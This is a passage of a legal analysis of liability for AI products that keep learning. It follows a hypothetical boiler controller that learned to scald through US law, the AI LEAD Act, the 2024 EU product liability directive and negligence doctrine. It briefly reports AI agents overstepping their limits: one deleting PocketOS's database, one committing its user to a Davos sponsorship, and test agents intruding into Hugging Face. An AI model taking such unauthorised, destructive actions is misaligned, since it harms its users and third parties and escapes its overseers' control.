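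### Can a product alter itself?

A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered the product after sale and that the alteration caused the injury. The classic example is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), from New York's highest court. A customer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through the hole and was crushed. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design because the customer had destroyed the safety feature.

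The boiler firm might be able to say the same of a controller that rewrote its own settings, and the wording of section 402A offers some support. The section requires the product to reach the user without substantial change, and this requirement is not limited to changes made by a person. Under an official comment to the section, a seller is also not liable if the product was safe when delivered and mishandling "or other causes" later made it harmful.

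The same comment also undermines the defence, because delivering a product in a safe condition includes taking the precautions it needs to "remain safe for a normal length of time" in normal use. Its examples are packaging and sterilisation, since its drafters were thinking of food, but the principle covers products that change without anyone touching them, so a maker has to plan for milk souring or rubber perishing. Learned behaviour is closer to perishing rubber than to the hole in the safety gate, because the maker chose a technology that changes and could have tested how it changes.

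The firm's own choices weaken the defence further. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same New York court considered a forklift truck with a detachable overhead guard. It held that removal of the guard was not an automatic defence, because a jury might find that the maker had deliberately built the truck to work without it. The case against the firm is stronger, because the boiler controller removed its own safeguard on a date the firm had chosen.

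Sharkey finds more support in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that makers of turbines and other ship's equipment could have a duty to warn of the danger from asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey concludes that an AI manufacturer may likewise be liable for what others add downstream, if it had reason to expect the additions. That may be too broad, because *DeVries* was a maritime case about warnings, and the Court confined the duty to products that require the dangerous part. The ruling would help someone injured by a learning controller, which cannot work without learned settings, more than someone injured by a model that a stranger retrained for a purpose its developer never intended.

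Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, challenge the defence on different grounds. They describe systems whose users set the goals while the AI works out the means. Where nobody can separate the two contributions, they would use strict or no-fault compensation schemes instead of tracing causes. No court has the power to set up such a scheme by itself, but their description helps explain why it would be odd to blame the owner for altering the controller. The owner wanted cheap hot water, as the firm intended, and the controller worked out how to supply it.

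The alteration defence should therefore fail in the boiler case, though no appeal court seems to have ruled on a product that became dangerous through learning. The defence would have a much better chance if the owner had bypassed a working temperature limiter. If the defence fails, a court would probably let a jury decide the design claim, and the neighbour would have a good chance of winning because the boiler had no limiter.

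### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill called the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, at least for claims under the Act. It would also let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court.

Section 101 of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives a claimant four grounds for suing a developer:

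- *Careless design.* The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm.
- *Careless warnings.* The developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- *Broken promise.* The system did not live up to an express warranty, meaning a specific factual claim or promise about it.
- *Strict liability.* The system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when the developer sold or distributed it, however careful the developer had been.

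Much of the bill puts existing law into federal form. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of it to a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for states. The bill keeps the time-of-sale rule, and a claimant alleging careless design must prove that a reasonable alternative existed at that time, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not clearly require this proof for strict liability claims, so lawyers would argue about whether a claimant could avoid the requirement by suing on that ground.

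For systems that change, the most relevant words are in the definition of "design", which includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A claimant would argue that this covers a strategy the controller learned in month 17. But the surrounding words refer to the processes used to *produce* the system, so a court could limit the definition to skills or behaviors that emerge in training. Unfortunately, the drafters left this open, even though it is close to the central question.

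The bill is much clearer about alteration. A "substantial modification" is a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, and that changes the system's purpose or how it works. A system's changes to itself do not meet that definition. Even when a deployer makes a substantial modification, the developer avoids strict liability only for harm that the modification alone caused.

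A deployer who substantially modifies a system, or intentionally misuses it, becomes liable as if it were the developer. Using the system as the developer intended does not count as either. But a deployer can also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, including for personal purposes, which seems to cover the homeowner, although the sponsors presumably had companies in mind. If the boiler firm went bankrupt, a court might be able to order the homeowner to pay the neighbour's 400,000, which the homeowner could then try to recover from the firm.

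The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a person's rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system. The firm's notice would then do little to protect it from claims by the owner, who is the only person who might have agreed to the notice.

Bexis (2025), writing on the defence lawyers' blog Drug and Device Law, objects to two other provisions of the bill. Under the first, an AI system that breaks an applicable safety rule would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses, while obeying the rule would only be evidence in the developer's favour. The second covers financial and reputational injury, which ordinary product liability mostly leaves out. Bexis is right that these would be large changes. The second would have given PocketOS a claim for its lost data, which it probably doesn't have under existing product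 law, and would expose developers to many more such suits.

In mid-2026, PolicySoup's tracking page *AI LEAD Act* listed the bill as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee. Illinois has a similar bill, and members of Congress proposed more AI liability bills in October 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports one from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents.

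S. 2937 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, a month before the boiler firm sells its first controller. A reintroduced version could still affect the neighbour's case. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the present bill would apply to any suit that begins after it becomes law, even if the injury happened earlier.

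## Applying the EU product liability directive of 2024

If the neighbour lives in the European Union, the lawyer can begin with the 2024 product liability directive, which was written partly to address products that learn. Like its 1985 predecessor, it makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. It also requires courts to consider what a product can learn after release and when it left the manufacturer's control.

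Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, the neighbour can't rely on the directive against the firm, because directives don't bind private parties directly. A court there would interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the neighbour might have a separate claim against the state for the delay. The national laws should differ little, since Article 3 forbids rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's unless the directive provides otherwise.

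The new rules cover products first marketed after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, while the old directive covered only products marketed before that date, so neither covered products first marketed on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by correcting the date. A controller is first marketed when someone first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU. If the firm had delivered some units to a European wholesaler in November 2026, the 1985 directive would govern those units, even if homeowners bought them in February 2027.

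### Products, services and information

The directive's definition of a product includes software, which settles for Europe a question that American courts are still considering in *Raine* and similar cases. Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), to give the law its formal title, adds that it makes no difference whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud. It also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a directive's articles. They guide courts but cannot override the articles.)

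Moving the learning to its own servers as a paid service might have helped the boiler firm in the United States, but it would help much less in Europe. A digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions counts as a component of the product if the manufacturer supplies it or consents to its supply. The examples in recital 17 include a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, and such a service closely resembles a boiler controller.

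Other services and mere information remain outside the directive. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), from the European Law Institute, an independent law reform body, proposes distinguishing products from services by who is actually using the software. The institute calls this test tentative until the EU's Court of Justice rules. For example, someone who drives their own car uses a product, while someone who takes a taxi buys a service from the company that uses the car. For software, the test depends on who chose it, who decides when it runs, who provides its inputs and who checks the results. A companion chatbot easily qualifies as a product because the customer does all of these things.

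The institute also distinguishes text that a system displays from text that it generates. In its example, a social media user finds an old home remedy for a skin disease in which a typing error has turned eight minutes into eight hours. If the platform's AI only shows the old post, the error is information and the directive does not apply. If the AI writes the recipe from various sources, its functioning caused the injury and the exclusion for information does not protect the platform. A claimant in a case like *Garcia* would therefore have less need to separate the app's design from its characters' words.

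Izquierdo Grau reads the directive more narrowly. He thinks AI systems will generally be covered as parts of a machine, and he doubts that the directive covers a chatbot supplied as an online service. His reading is hard to reconcile with recital 13, which expressly includes standalone software and software supplied as a service. The disagreement does not affect the boiler firm, because it sold a machine.

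### What the neighbour can recover

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner used it exclusively for professional purposes; and the loss of data not used professionally. The directive does not cover the defective product itself, so the homeowner cannot use it to claim the price of the controller.

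The neighbour's burn is a personal injury, so the neighbour can recover the resulting 250,000 euros of economic loss anywhere in the EU. Whether the neighbour can also recover the 150,000 euros for pain and suffering depends on national law. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, regrets that the member states did not agree on a common rule, but notes that France and Germany already allow such damages in product cases. In either country the neighbour could claim the full 400,000 euros. The directive removes the member states' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability, which Germany had used.

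Because of these limits, the directive does not cover many of the losses that AI agents cause. PocketOS would have no claim for its deleted database because it is a company and used the data for professional purposes. The man whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos would also have no claim, because his loss was purely financial. In this respect the directive is much narrower than the American AI LEAD Act would be.

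If the firm is based outside the EU, the neighbour can also sue the importer or the firm's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the neighbour can sue the company that stored and dispatched the controllers. These businesses are liable even though they had no control over what the controllers learned.

### Defect in a product that learns

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release.

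The European Union's lawmakers explained in recital 32 that they added this factor because people may legitimately expect a manufacturer to design its algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. They wrote that a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should ...".

Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect, so developers are not liable for every harmful surprise, even though a literal reading of the recital would make them so. But the recital rules out the defence that the controller, rather than the firm, came up with the dangerous strategy. It also supports the neighbour's argument that the defect lies in a design that allowed the controller to learn such a strategy.

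The directive contains no formula for deciding how safe a learning product must be. Izquierdo Grau describes two tests proposed by other Spanish scholars. The first is whether the product substantially reduces the risk compared with a person doing the same task. The second, much like the test in the American *Restatement (Third)*, is whether the manufacturer could have avoided the danger by a reasonable alternative. Comparison with a person may suit a self-driving car but makes little sense for the controller, because a careful homeowner and an ordinary thermostat both keep a tank below scalding temperature.

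Wagner expects design cases to depend on costs and benefits, whatever the directive calls the test, because nobody is entitled to the maximum possible safety. Germany's highest civil court already weighs risk against utility in design cases, so a German court would probably be interested in the cost comparison from the American claim. France's highest civil court has refused to do this weighing for medicines.

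Recital 30 would also allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If the neighbour proves that the design was defective, the owners of the other 9,999 controllers and their visitors could benefit from that finding. A finding that the only defect was a strategy one controller learned in one house could not help them.

### Control and the later-defect defence

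Article 11 keeps the old defence for a manufacturer that can prove that the defect probably did not exist when it marketed the product. This *later-defect defence* is the main obstacle for anyone injured by something a product learned. The directive removes the defence if the defect results from any of the following, provided that it is within the manufacturer's control:

- a related digital service;
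- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of the updates needed to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification of the product.

Under the directive, a manufacturer has *manufacturer's control* when it adds a component to the product or modifies it, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through another company. According to Recital 19, the product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as that ability lasts. The manufacturer need not have sent an update or even looked at the product since the sale.

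If the boiler firm had kept its update channel open, the neighbour would have a straightforward case, because the firm could have sent a correction in month 17 and did not. The firm could not argue that the controller was safe in February 2027, because the defect would result from software, or a missing update, within its control.

Izquierdo Grau treats this continuing control as decisive. He sorts faults in learning into poor data, wrong decisions by the algorithm and bad performance of new functions, and argues that a manufacturer with control can correct all of them.

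### Does closing the update channel work?

The firm will argue that its control ended in February 2028, when it lost the ability to supply updates. The controller first overheated the tank five months later. If the learned strategy was the defect, it arose after both the sale and the end of the firm's control, so the later-defect defence applies and none of its exceptions does. The firm will add that it was free to close the update channel, since under recital 51 the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates.

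Wagner's account of the directive gives this argument some support. He thinks its basic principle is that liability follows control over a risk, and he sums up one of its rules as "No control, no liability." However, that rule protects a company when someone else connects its digital service to a product without the company's consent. The boiler firm designed the product, sold it and decided when to leave.

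Wagner also rejects recital 51's claim that the directive imposes no duty to provide updates. He argues that if a manufacturer is liable when a missing update makes its product unsafe, it has an implied duty to provide one. He is right about a manufacturer that still has control of its product, but the duty seems to end when the control does. A firm that could send a safety update and chose not to would then be liable, while a firm that had destroyed its ability to send one might not be. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted to reward the second firm, but the wording of Article 11 allows it to argue that it is not liable.

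The neighbour's simplest reply is that the firm may still have control. Closing a remote channel does not necessarily end the firm's ability to supply updates, because the definition doesn't require updates to travel over the internet. The firm arguably keeps that ability if a technician could load new software through a service port, or if it could pay a heating company to do so. To be sure of ending its control, the firm would have to make the controllers impossible to repair, which would be even harder to defend as a design.

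The design claim from the American case is a better answer, because the later-defect defence doesn't apply if the design was already defective at release. The European Law Institute similarly considers that when AI becomes defective through learning after it reaches the market, the design will typically be the cause, so the manufacturer can still be liable. The institute also treats such learning as occurring under the manufacturer's control, which is less convincing once the manufacturer can no longer supply updates. But a claimant who proves a design defect does not need to rely on the manufacturer's control over later learning.

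The neighbour could also argue that the learning software is still within the firm's control because the firm installed it. The definition of control covers a manufacturer's integration of a component separately from its ability to supply updates, and recital 18 supports this reading. If a court accepted this argument, the firm could not use the later-defect defence for software it had installed, however long ago. But the rule about losing the ability to update would then be almost pointless for any product sold with its software installed. A court may therefore prefer to limit the exception to software that the manufacturer can still change.

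Finally, the date on which the firm gave up control helps it less than it might expect. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after the sale, Article 7 requires the court to consider the moment when the product left that control. For the boiler firm this is February 2028, when the controller was still learning, the owner lost the veto and the firm lost its means of repair. The controller was less safe then than when it was sold, and the firm had a year of operating data that might have revealed the danger.

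| What the court regards as the defect | Update channel still open in month 20 | Update channel closed in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy learned in month 17 | The firm is liable and has no later-defect defence | The firm probably has the defence, unless its installed software still counts as within its control |
| The design that allowed the strategy | The firm is liable | The firm is liable |

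The second row seems the more likely outcome on these facts, mainly because of recital 32 and the missing limiter. Closing the channel would help a more careful firm. Suppose it had fitted a reliable temperature limit, and in 2031 someone discovered a way to disable the limit that nobody could have designed against in 2027. The firm would be liable for failing to send an update if the channel were open, but would have a good chance of escaping liability if it were closed.

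Even then, the claimant could point out that recital 30 lists a product's expected lifespan among the things that shape public expectations. People keep heating controllers for many years, so a court might decide that a controller its maker can no longer fix after 12 months was never as safe as people were entitled to expect.

### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer can also escape liability under the *development-risk defence* by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so the firm cannot rely on its own engineers' failure to notice the problem.

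The defence could be very wide for AI, because a developer could say of almost any learned behaviour that nobody could have predicted it. *Development risks defence in the digital age*, written about the proposal for the directive, argues that injured people would then be unable to claim for this type of product, and that lawmakers should abolish the defence for it or courts should interpret it very restrictively. The directive kept the defence. Much will depend on what a manufacturer must have been unable to discover. The defect the neighbour alleges is that the design lets some controllers learn to overheat tanks. The neighbour's engineer found this by simulation, using methods available before the sale, so the defence should fail on those facts, even though nobody in 2027 could have known that this controller would overheat this tank in July 2028.

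The defence would be stronger for a developer whose model acquired a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal. Keeping control of the model would weaken the defence, because the relevant knowledge includes what people learned while the product remained within the developer's control. A developer that can still update the model in 2030 is held to the scientific knowledge of that year, while one that gave up control in 2028 is not. Giving up control is therefore an advantage in a field where testing methods improve quickly.

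Some countries restrict the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg refused it for all products, Spain refused it for food and medicines, and France refused it for products derived from the human body. Wagner writes that most member states have disallowed it, but this appears to be a mistake. States that want to keep such rules have until 9 December 2026 to notify the European Commission. States may also adopt new restrictions, but only for specific categories of product, and only if the restrictions serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. A state could perhaps withdraw the defence for home appliances that keep learning, but it would have to notify the Commission and then wait up to six months for an opinion.

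So the boiler firm could raise the defence in Spain or France, whose exclusions do not cover heating controllers, but probably not in Finland or Luxembourg if those two countries keep their current rules.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For a product that learns, this could be so expensive that few people would try, so the directive makes proof easier in two ways.

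Once the neighbour has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the firm to present technical material in an understandable form. Under Recital 42, the evidence includes documents that the firm would have to create by compiling what it has. Handing over a drive containing 20 months of unlabelled sensor readings might therefore not satisfy the order.

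The court must also presume a defect in certain situations, unless the firm proves otherwise:

- The firm does not disclose the evidence it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of damage. Recital 46 includes products without the logging equipment that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

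Dangerously hot water from a household tap plausibly counts as an obvious malfunction. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage, and burns are an expected result of an overheated tank.

A further presumption covers less obvious cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as one source of such complexity. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case difficult. This could matter a great deal to someone injured by an AI agent whose behaviour even its developer cannot fully explain.

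The duty to disclose may not help the claimant if evidence has been deleted, because it covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the boiler firm erased the controller's first-year data when it closed the channel, it may have nothing to disclose and could argue that it has not broken the duty. The neighbour would then have to rely on the other presumptions, or on national rules about destroying evidence.

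But the firm may need the same data more than the neighbour does. A presumption that the controller was defective in October 2028 does not show when the defect arose, and the firm has to prove that it probably did not exist in February 2027. Without the early data, the firm would have trouble proving that the same design, in the same house, would not have produced the same result from the start. In an American court, the neighbour would have to prove that the defect existed in February 2027, so the missing data would mainly help the firm.

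### The ten-year limit and self-modification

The neighbour has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. If they knew all this on the day of the accident, the period ends in October 2031. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product was marketed, whatever the victim knew. For the controllers, that is February 2037. This ten-year limit is extended to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear, but the extension does not cover a scald.

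This limit hardly matters to the neighbour, but it would matter to someone scalded by a controller in 2038. Izquierdo Grau considers a fixed period unsuitable for products that keep learning, because they may develop new defects after it ends. He proposes starting the ten years when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. His reasoning is attractive, but under Article 17 the period starts on the date of marketing, and a court could not easily substitute another date. He also concedes that ten years may be long enough in practice because technology becomes obsolete so quickly, though boilers become obsolete more slowly than phones.

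Under the directive, a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period. Recital 40 includes modifications "due to the continuous learning of an AI system", and treats the changed product as marketed "at the time that modification is actually made". If a controller substantially modified itself in July 2028, the new period would start then.

| What starts the ten years | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
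| The sale, under the general rule | February 2027 | February 2037 |
| The end of the firm's control, as Izquierdo Grau proposes | February 2028 | February 2038 |
| The learned overheating, if it is a substantial modification | July 2028 | July 2038 |

Whether the controller's learning counts as a substantial modification depends first on product safety law. Where that law sets a threshold, the directive adopts it. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets one for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Recital 128, changes from continued learning are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed before release. A provider could hardly have determined in advance that its controller would learn to scald people, so the recital probably wouldn't protect the firm if the act applied.

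Where no such threshold exists, the directive has its own test. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. The overheating clearly increased the risk, but the firm could dispute whether the controller's performance has changed, since it still heats water.

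The firm would find it awkward to argue that it had foreseen the change. If its risk assessment covered controllers that learn to overheat tanks, there was no substantial modification and the ten-year period would not restart. But the firm would be admitting that it knew of the danger when it sold the controllers without a limiter, and it would lose the development-risk defence.

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then markets it again or puts it into service, legally becomes its manufacturer and can be liable for its defects. This could apply to a company that retrains an AI model and sells the result, though the company can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect. The rule does not apply to people who modify products privately. Wagner gives the example of someone who turns a pickup truck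 into a sports car in their free time and then sells it. The rule also does not apply to the homeowner, who did not modify the controller.

That leaves only the firm, which will say that it never marketed the modified version. The neighbour can reply that recital 40 expressly covers self-modification, and that the recital would achieve very little if nobody were responsible for the result. If a court agreed, the firm would have marketed a new product in July 2028 that already contained the dangerous strategy. This would affect the time limit and also give another reason for the later-defect defence to fail. But the articles do not state this clearly, so a careful lawyer would still base the claim on the original design.

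### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK left the EU before the new directive was adopted, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 model, including the later-defect defence. The act covers goods and electricity, so it is uncertain whether it applies to standalone software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of these rules in 2025.

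Australia's consumer law defines goods to include computer software, and did so well before EU law covered software. In other respects it resembles the British act. A product has a safety defect if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist at the time of supply, and it can also use the development-risk defence. Claims end ten years after the manufacturer supplied the goods.

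Neither statute extends a manufacturer's liability on the ground that it can still update the product. Under them, the boiler firm would gain nothing by closing its update channel, and the neighbour would have to win on the design as it stood in February 2027. The firm would gain something by giving up control in the EU, the only one of these jurisdictions where keeping control deprives it of a defence.

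## Applying negligence to the decision to give up control

Negligence law covers the firm's conduct on any date, so it can apply to a decision that managers made in early 2028 to save money, whereas product liability law mostly concerns the state of the controller when the firm sold it. Negligence also applies whether or not a court regards an AI system as a product. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, calls negligence attractive to claimants because it is flexible and widely available, but expects courts in different places to apply it inconsistently.

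The neighbour's lawyer can look for carelessness at three moments, and needs to prove it at only one of them.

| Moment | The alleged carelessness | The firm's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Design, before February 2027 | Selling a learning controller with no temperature limiter and too little testing | Nobody could have predicted the strategy it learned |
| Giving up control, February 2028 | Closing the update channel just as the owner's veto ended | Keeping control would have cost too much |
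| Failure to act, July to October 2028 | Neither stopping the overheating nor warning owners | The firm did not know and could not intervene |

Carelessness in the design is probably the easiest kind to prove. According to Herbosch, software developers' two main duties are to develop reliable software and to tell users how to use it reliably. A developer need not improve a system forever, because further training eventually costs more than it is worth. But a jury could easily find the firm careless if it spent only a few weeks testing a product that would learn for years, when it could have run the engineer's simulation. Herbosch also expects a careful developer to keep accurate performance logs, especially for systems that go on learning, so a firm that deleted its first year of data would struggle to show it had taken care.

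### Whether the duty outlasts the control

The firm will deny that, by October 2028, it owed the neighbour any duty. Taylor Wessing's warning about developers who keep no control supports this position. So does the old common law principle that people ordinarily have no duty to rescue strangers from dangers they did not create.

But the firm did create this danger. Under section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (a different volume from the one on products), courts presume a duty when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm (Stapleton 2009). Selling 10,000 water-heating controllers that learn creates such a risk, and the presumption applies whether or not the firm can still control them. Yao likewise treats control as only one of the factors that tort law already uses, alongside authorisation, reliance and foreseeability.

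The firm may then argue that closing the channel was not dangerous conduct, since it merely stopped providing a service. Section 39 of the same *Restatement*, quoted in full by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, covers this argument. If a person's earlier conduct "creates a continuing risk of physical harm" of a kind characteristic of that conduct, the person must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if the earlier conduct was not wrongful. For example, a doctor who fitted a patient with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before anyone knew it was dangerous must warn the patient once the danger becomes apparent. The rule also applies to a driver whose car stalls and endangers other traffic.

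Section 39 suits the boiler case well because the controllers kept learning and scalds are a characteristic risk of equipment that heats water. The neighbour would not have to prove that the original design was careless. But the doctor's duty begins when the danger becomes apparent, and in February 2028 the firm had no dangerous setting on record. The neighbour would therefore have to argue that the danger was apparent from the design to anyone who thought about what an unsupervised controller might learn.

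Lawyers disagree about how new such duties are. Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There’s No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, argue that they involve conventional negligence. If so, a developer gains little by calling its departure an omission. Schwartz and Appel (2011), in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties Under the Third Restatement*, are warier of the *Restatement*'s reach. They open with a magazine article, co-written by one of its drafters, that recommended the *Restatement* to trial lawyers as "a powerful new tool".

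Steenson (2023) finds that states have responded differently to its approach to duty, and that some have rejected it outright. Arizona is one of these. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018, available from the Caselaw Access Project), the family of a man who died of cancer blamed asbestos dust that his father had brought home on his work clothes. Arizona's Supreme Court found no duty. It held that Arizona courts do not presume a duty, and that a plaintiff must base one on a recognised special relationship or on public policy. In Arizona, the neighbour would do better to rely on a manufacturer's long-established duty in designing a product than on a new duty not to abandon it.

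### Warnings and recalls

For sellers of products there is a more specific rule. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)* on products makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. A reasonable seller would give a warning when:

- it knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk;
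- it can reach them, and they can act on what it tells them;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A developer that can no longer update a system can still be careless in failing to warn about it. Suppose two other owners had complained of scalding water in August 2028. With the update channel closed, the firm could not have repaired anyone's controller remotely, but it could have written to every owner whose address it had, telling them to switch off the heating and check the tank. That would probably have prevented the accident in October.

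On the actual facts, nobody complained, and the firm had stopped collecting data that might have revealed the problem. An official comment to section 10 treats constant monitoring as too burdensome to require of most sellers, with prescription drugs and medical devices as the main exception. A firm that stops looking is therefore less likely to learn of a danger, and so less likely to owe a warning. Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem throughout AI development, where the prospect of liability can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing risks. A court could reduce this incentive by holding firms to what they should have known as well as what they knew. The case for requiring monitoring is stronger for a controller that rewrites its own settings for years than for a ladder, because the controller's dangers, like a drug's side effects, may emerge slowly.

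OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance about the Hugging Face intrusion, because it had kept the power to act. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that the company took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, but its staff had already let the tests continue after the June alert. If the agents had physically injured someone, the victim's lawyer would have started with the decision to let the tests continue.

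The duty to recall is much narrower than the duty to warn. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has specifically ordered a recall or the seller has begun one voluntarily, and the seller then handles it carelessly. No one had ordered the boiler firm to recall the controllers, so the neighbour can't base a claim on its failure to collect them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator for household products, might have ordered a recall if someone had reported the danger.

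German negligence law goes further on monitoring. Its courts have long required manufacturers to watch how their products perform in use. In a 1986 case about a Honda motorcycle, the highest civil court extended this duty to dangers from accessories made by other companies. In 2008 the same court held that the maker of some hospital-style care beds did not have to pay for refitting them, since a warning may be enough. So a German court would be more likely than an American one to criticise the boiler firm for no longer watching its product, but would not necessarily expect it to repair 10,000 controllers at its own expense.

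### A developer that can no longer act

The firm could not have stopped the controller from overheating the water in October 2028, and it will argue that failing to do the impossible is not careless. It may add that manufacturers routinely end support for old products, and that a duty to maintain every product for as long as someone uses it would have no obvious limit. These points are reasonable and probably defeat a claim that the firm should have shut the controller down remotely in month 17.

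They do not defeat a claim about February 2028, when the firm still had a choice. Courts already treat drivers this way. In *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), a driver with epilepsy had a seizure, crashed into a shop and injured a woman inside. He could not steer while unconscious, so any carelessness had to lie in his decision to drive. He had been taking his medication and had gone for years without a seizure. The California appeals court refused to hold him liable without negligence. A driver who had stopped taking the medication the week before would have had a much weaker defense, and being unconscious when he crashed would not have helped him.

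The developer's inability to act is therefore neither a complete excuse nor proof of carelessness. A court should consider what the developer knew, or should have known, when it was last able to act. When nobody can feasibly oversee an AI agent, Herbosch similarly focuses on the deployer's decision to use it and to keep using it. It seems fair to apply the same reasoning to a developer that decides to make oversight impossible.

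The boiler firm's choice looks worse because it withdrew two safeguards at once. If it had closed the channel but kept the owner's veto, the owner would still have had to approve the night-time setting in month 17. The owner might have approved it without thinking, but would have been able to refuse.

*Negligent entrustment* is the established rule most similar to liability for giving up control. It makes people liable for carelessly handing a dangerous thing to someone unfit to use it. A man who lends his car to a drunk friend no longer controls the car, but he is still liable if the friend runs someone over. Section 390 of the *Restatement (Second)* covers anyone who supplies an item to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise". The plaintiff in *Barsness v. General Diesel*, a 1986 North Dakota case published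 by Justia, invoked this section in a dispute over a crane.

The rule is useful in AI cases because the item need not be defective. Ramakrishnan lists the careless entrustment of dangerous but non-defective models among the harms that negligence can cover and product liability may not. A developer that gave a powerful hacking agent to a customer with a record of fraud would be an obvious defendant. The boiler firm is not one, because the homeowner was an ordinary buyer who did nothing dangerous with the controller. Section 390 concerns unfit people, so it would be a stretch to apply it to the firm for entrusting the boiler to an unfit AI. The ordinary duty of care already covers the firm's conduct.

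### Does unpredictability defeat foreseeability?

The firm's best general defence is that nobody could have foreseen what the controller would learn. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) collects the arguments for this view. Yavar Bathaee points out that AI models find patterns and solutions that no human would think of. If the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, a court can hardly expect a reasonable person to. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that when nobody can predict how a system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests and safeguards would be enough. On this view, a finding of negligence would punish a developer for omitting a precaution that no one could have identified.

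Herbosch replies that negligence law requires only the *category* of harm to be foreseeable. Abungu takes an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi that shows why. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, while the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, because each exposed others to the same range of dangers and neither could have predicted which harm would occur.

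For an injury like the neighbour's, Herbosch is right. But whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly a court describes it. "This controller will overheat this tank at night" is too narrow, because no defendant could foresee that much detail, while "An AI system may hurt somebody" is so broad that it would make every injury foreseeable. Courts generally ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", in the words of a Connecticut case that Abungu quotes. For a water heater, that plainly includes burns, but it probably doesn't include a controller learning to send threatening emails.

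The stage at which a court considers foreseeability matters too. Juries usually decide whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote, but judges decide whether a duty existed. Abungu describes three approaches to duty:

- In Oregon, courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable.
- In Iowa and Nebraska, they presume a duty unless strong reasons of policy or principle count against it.
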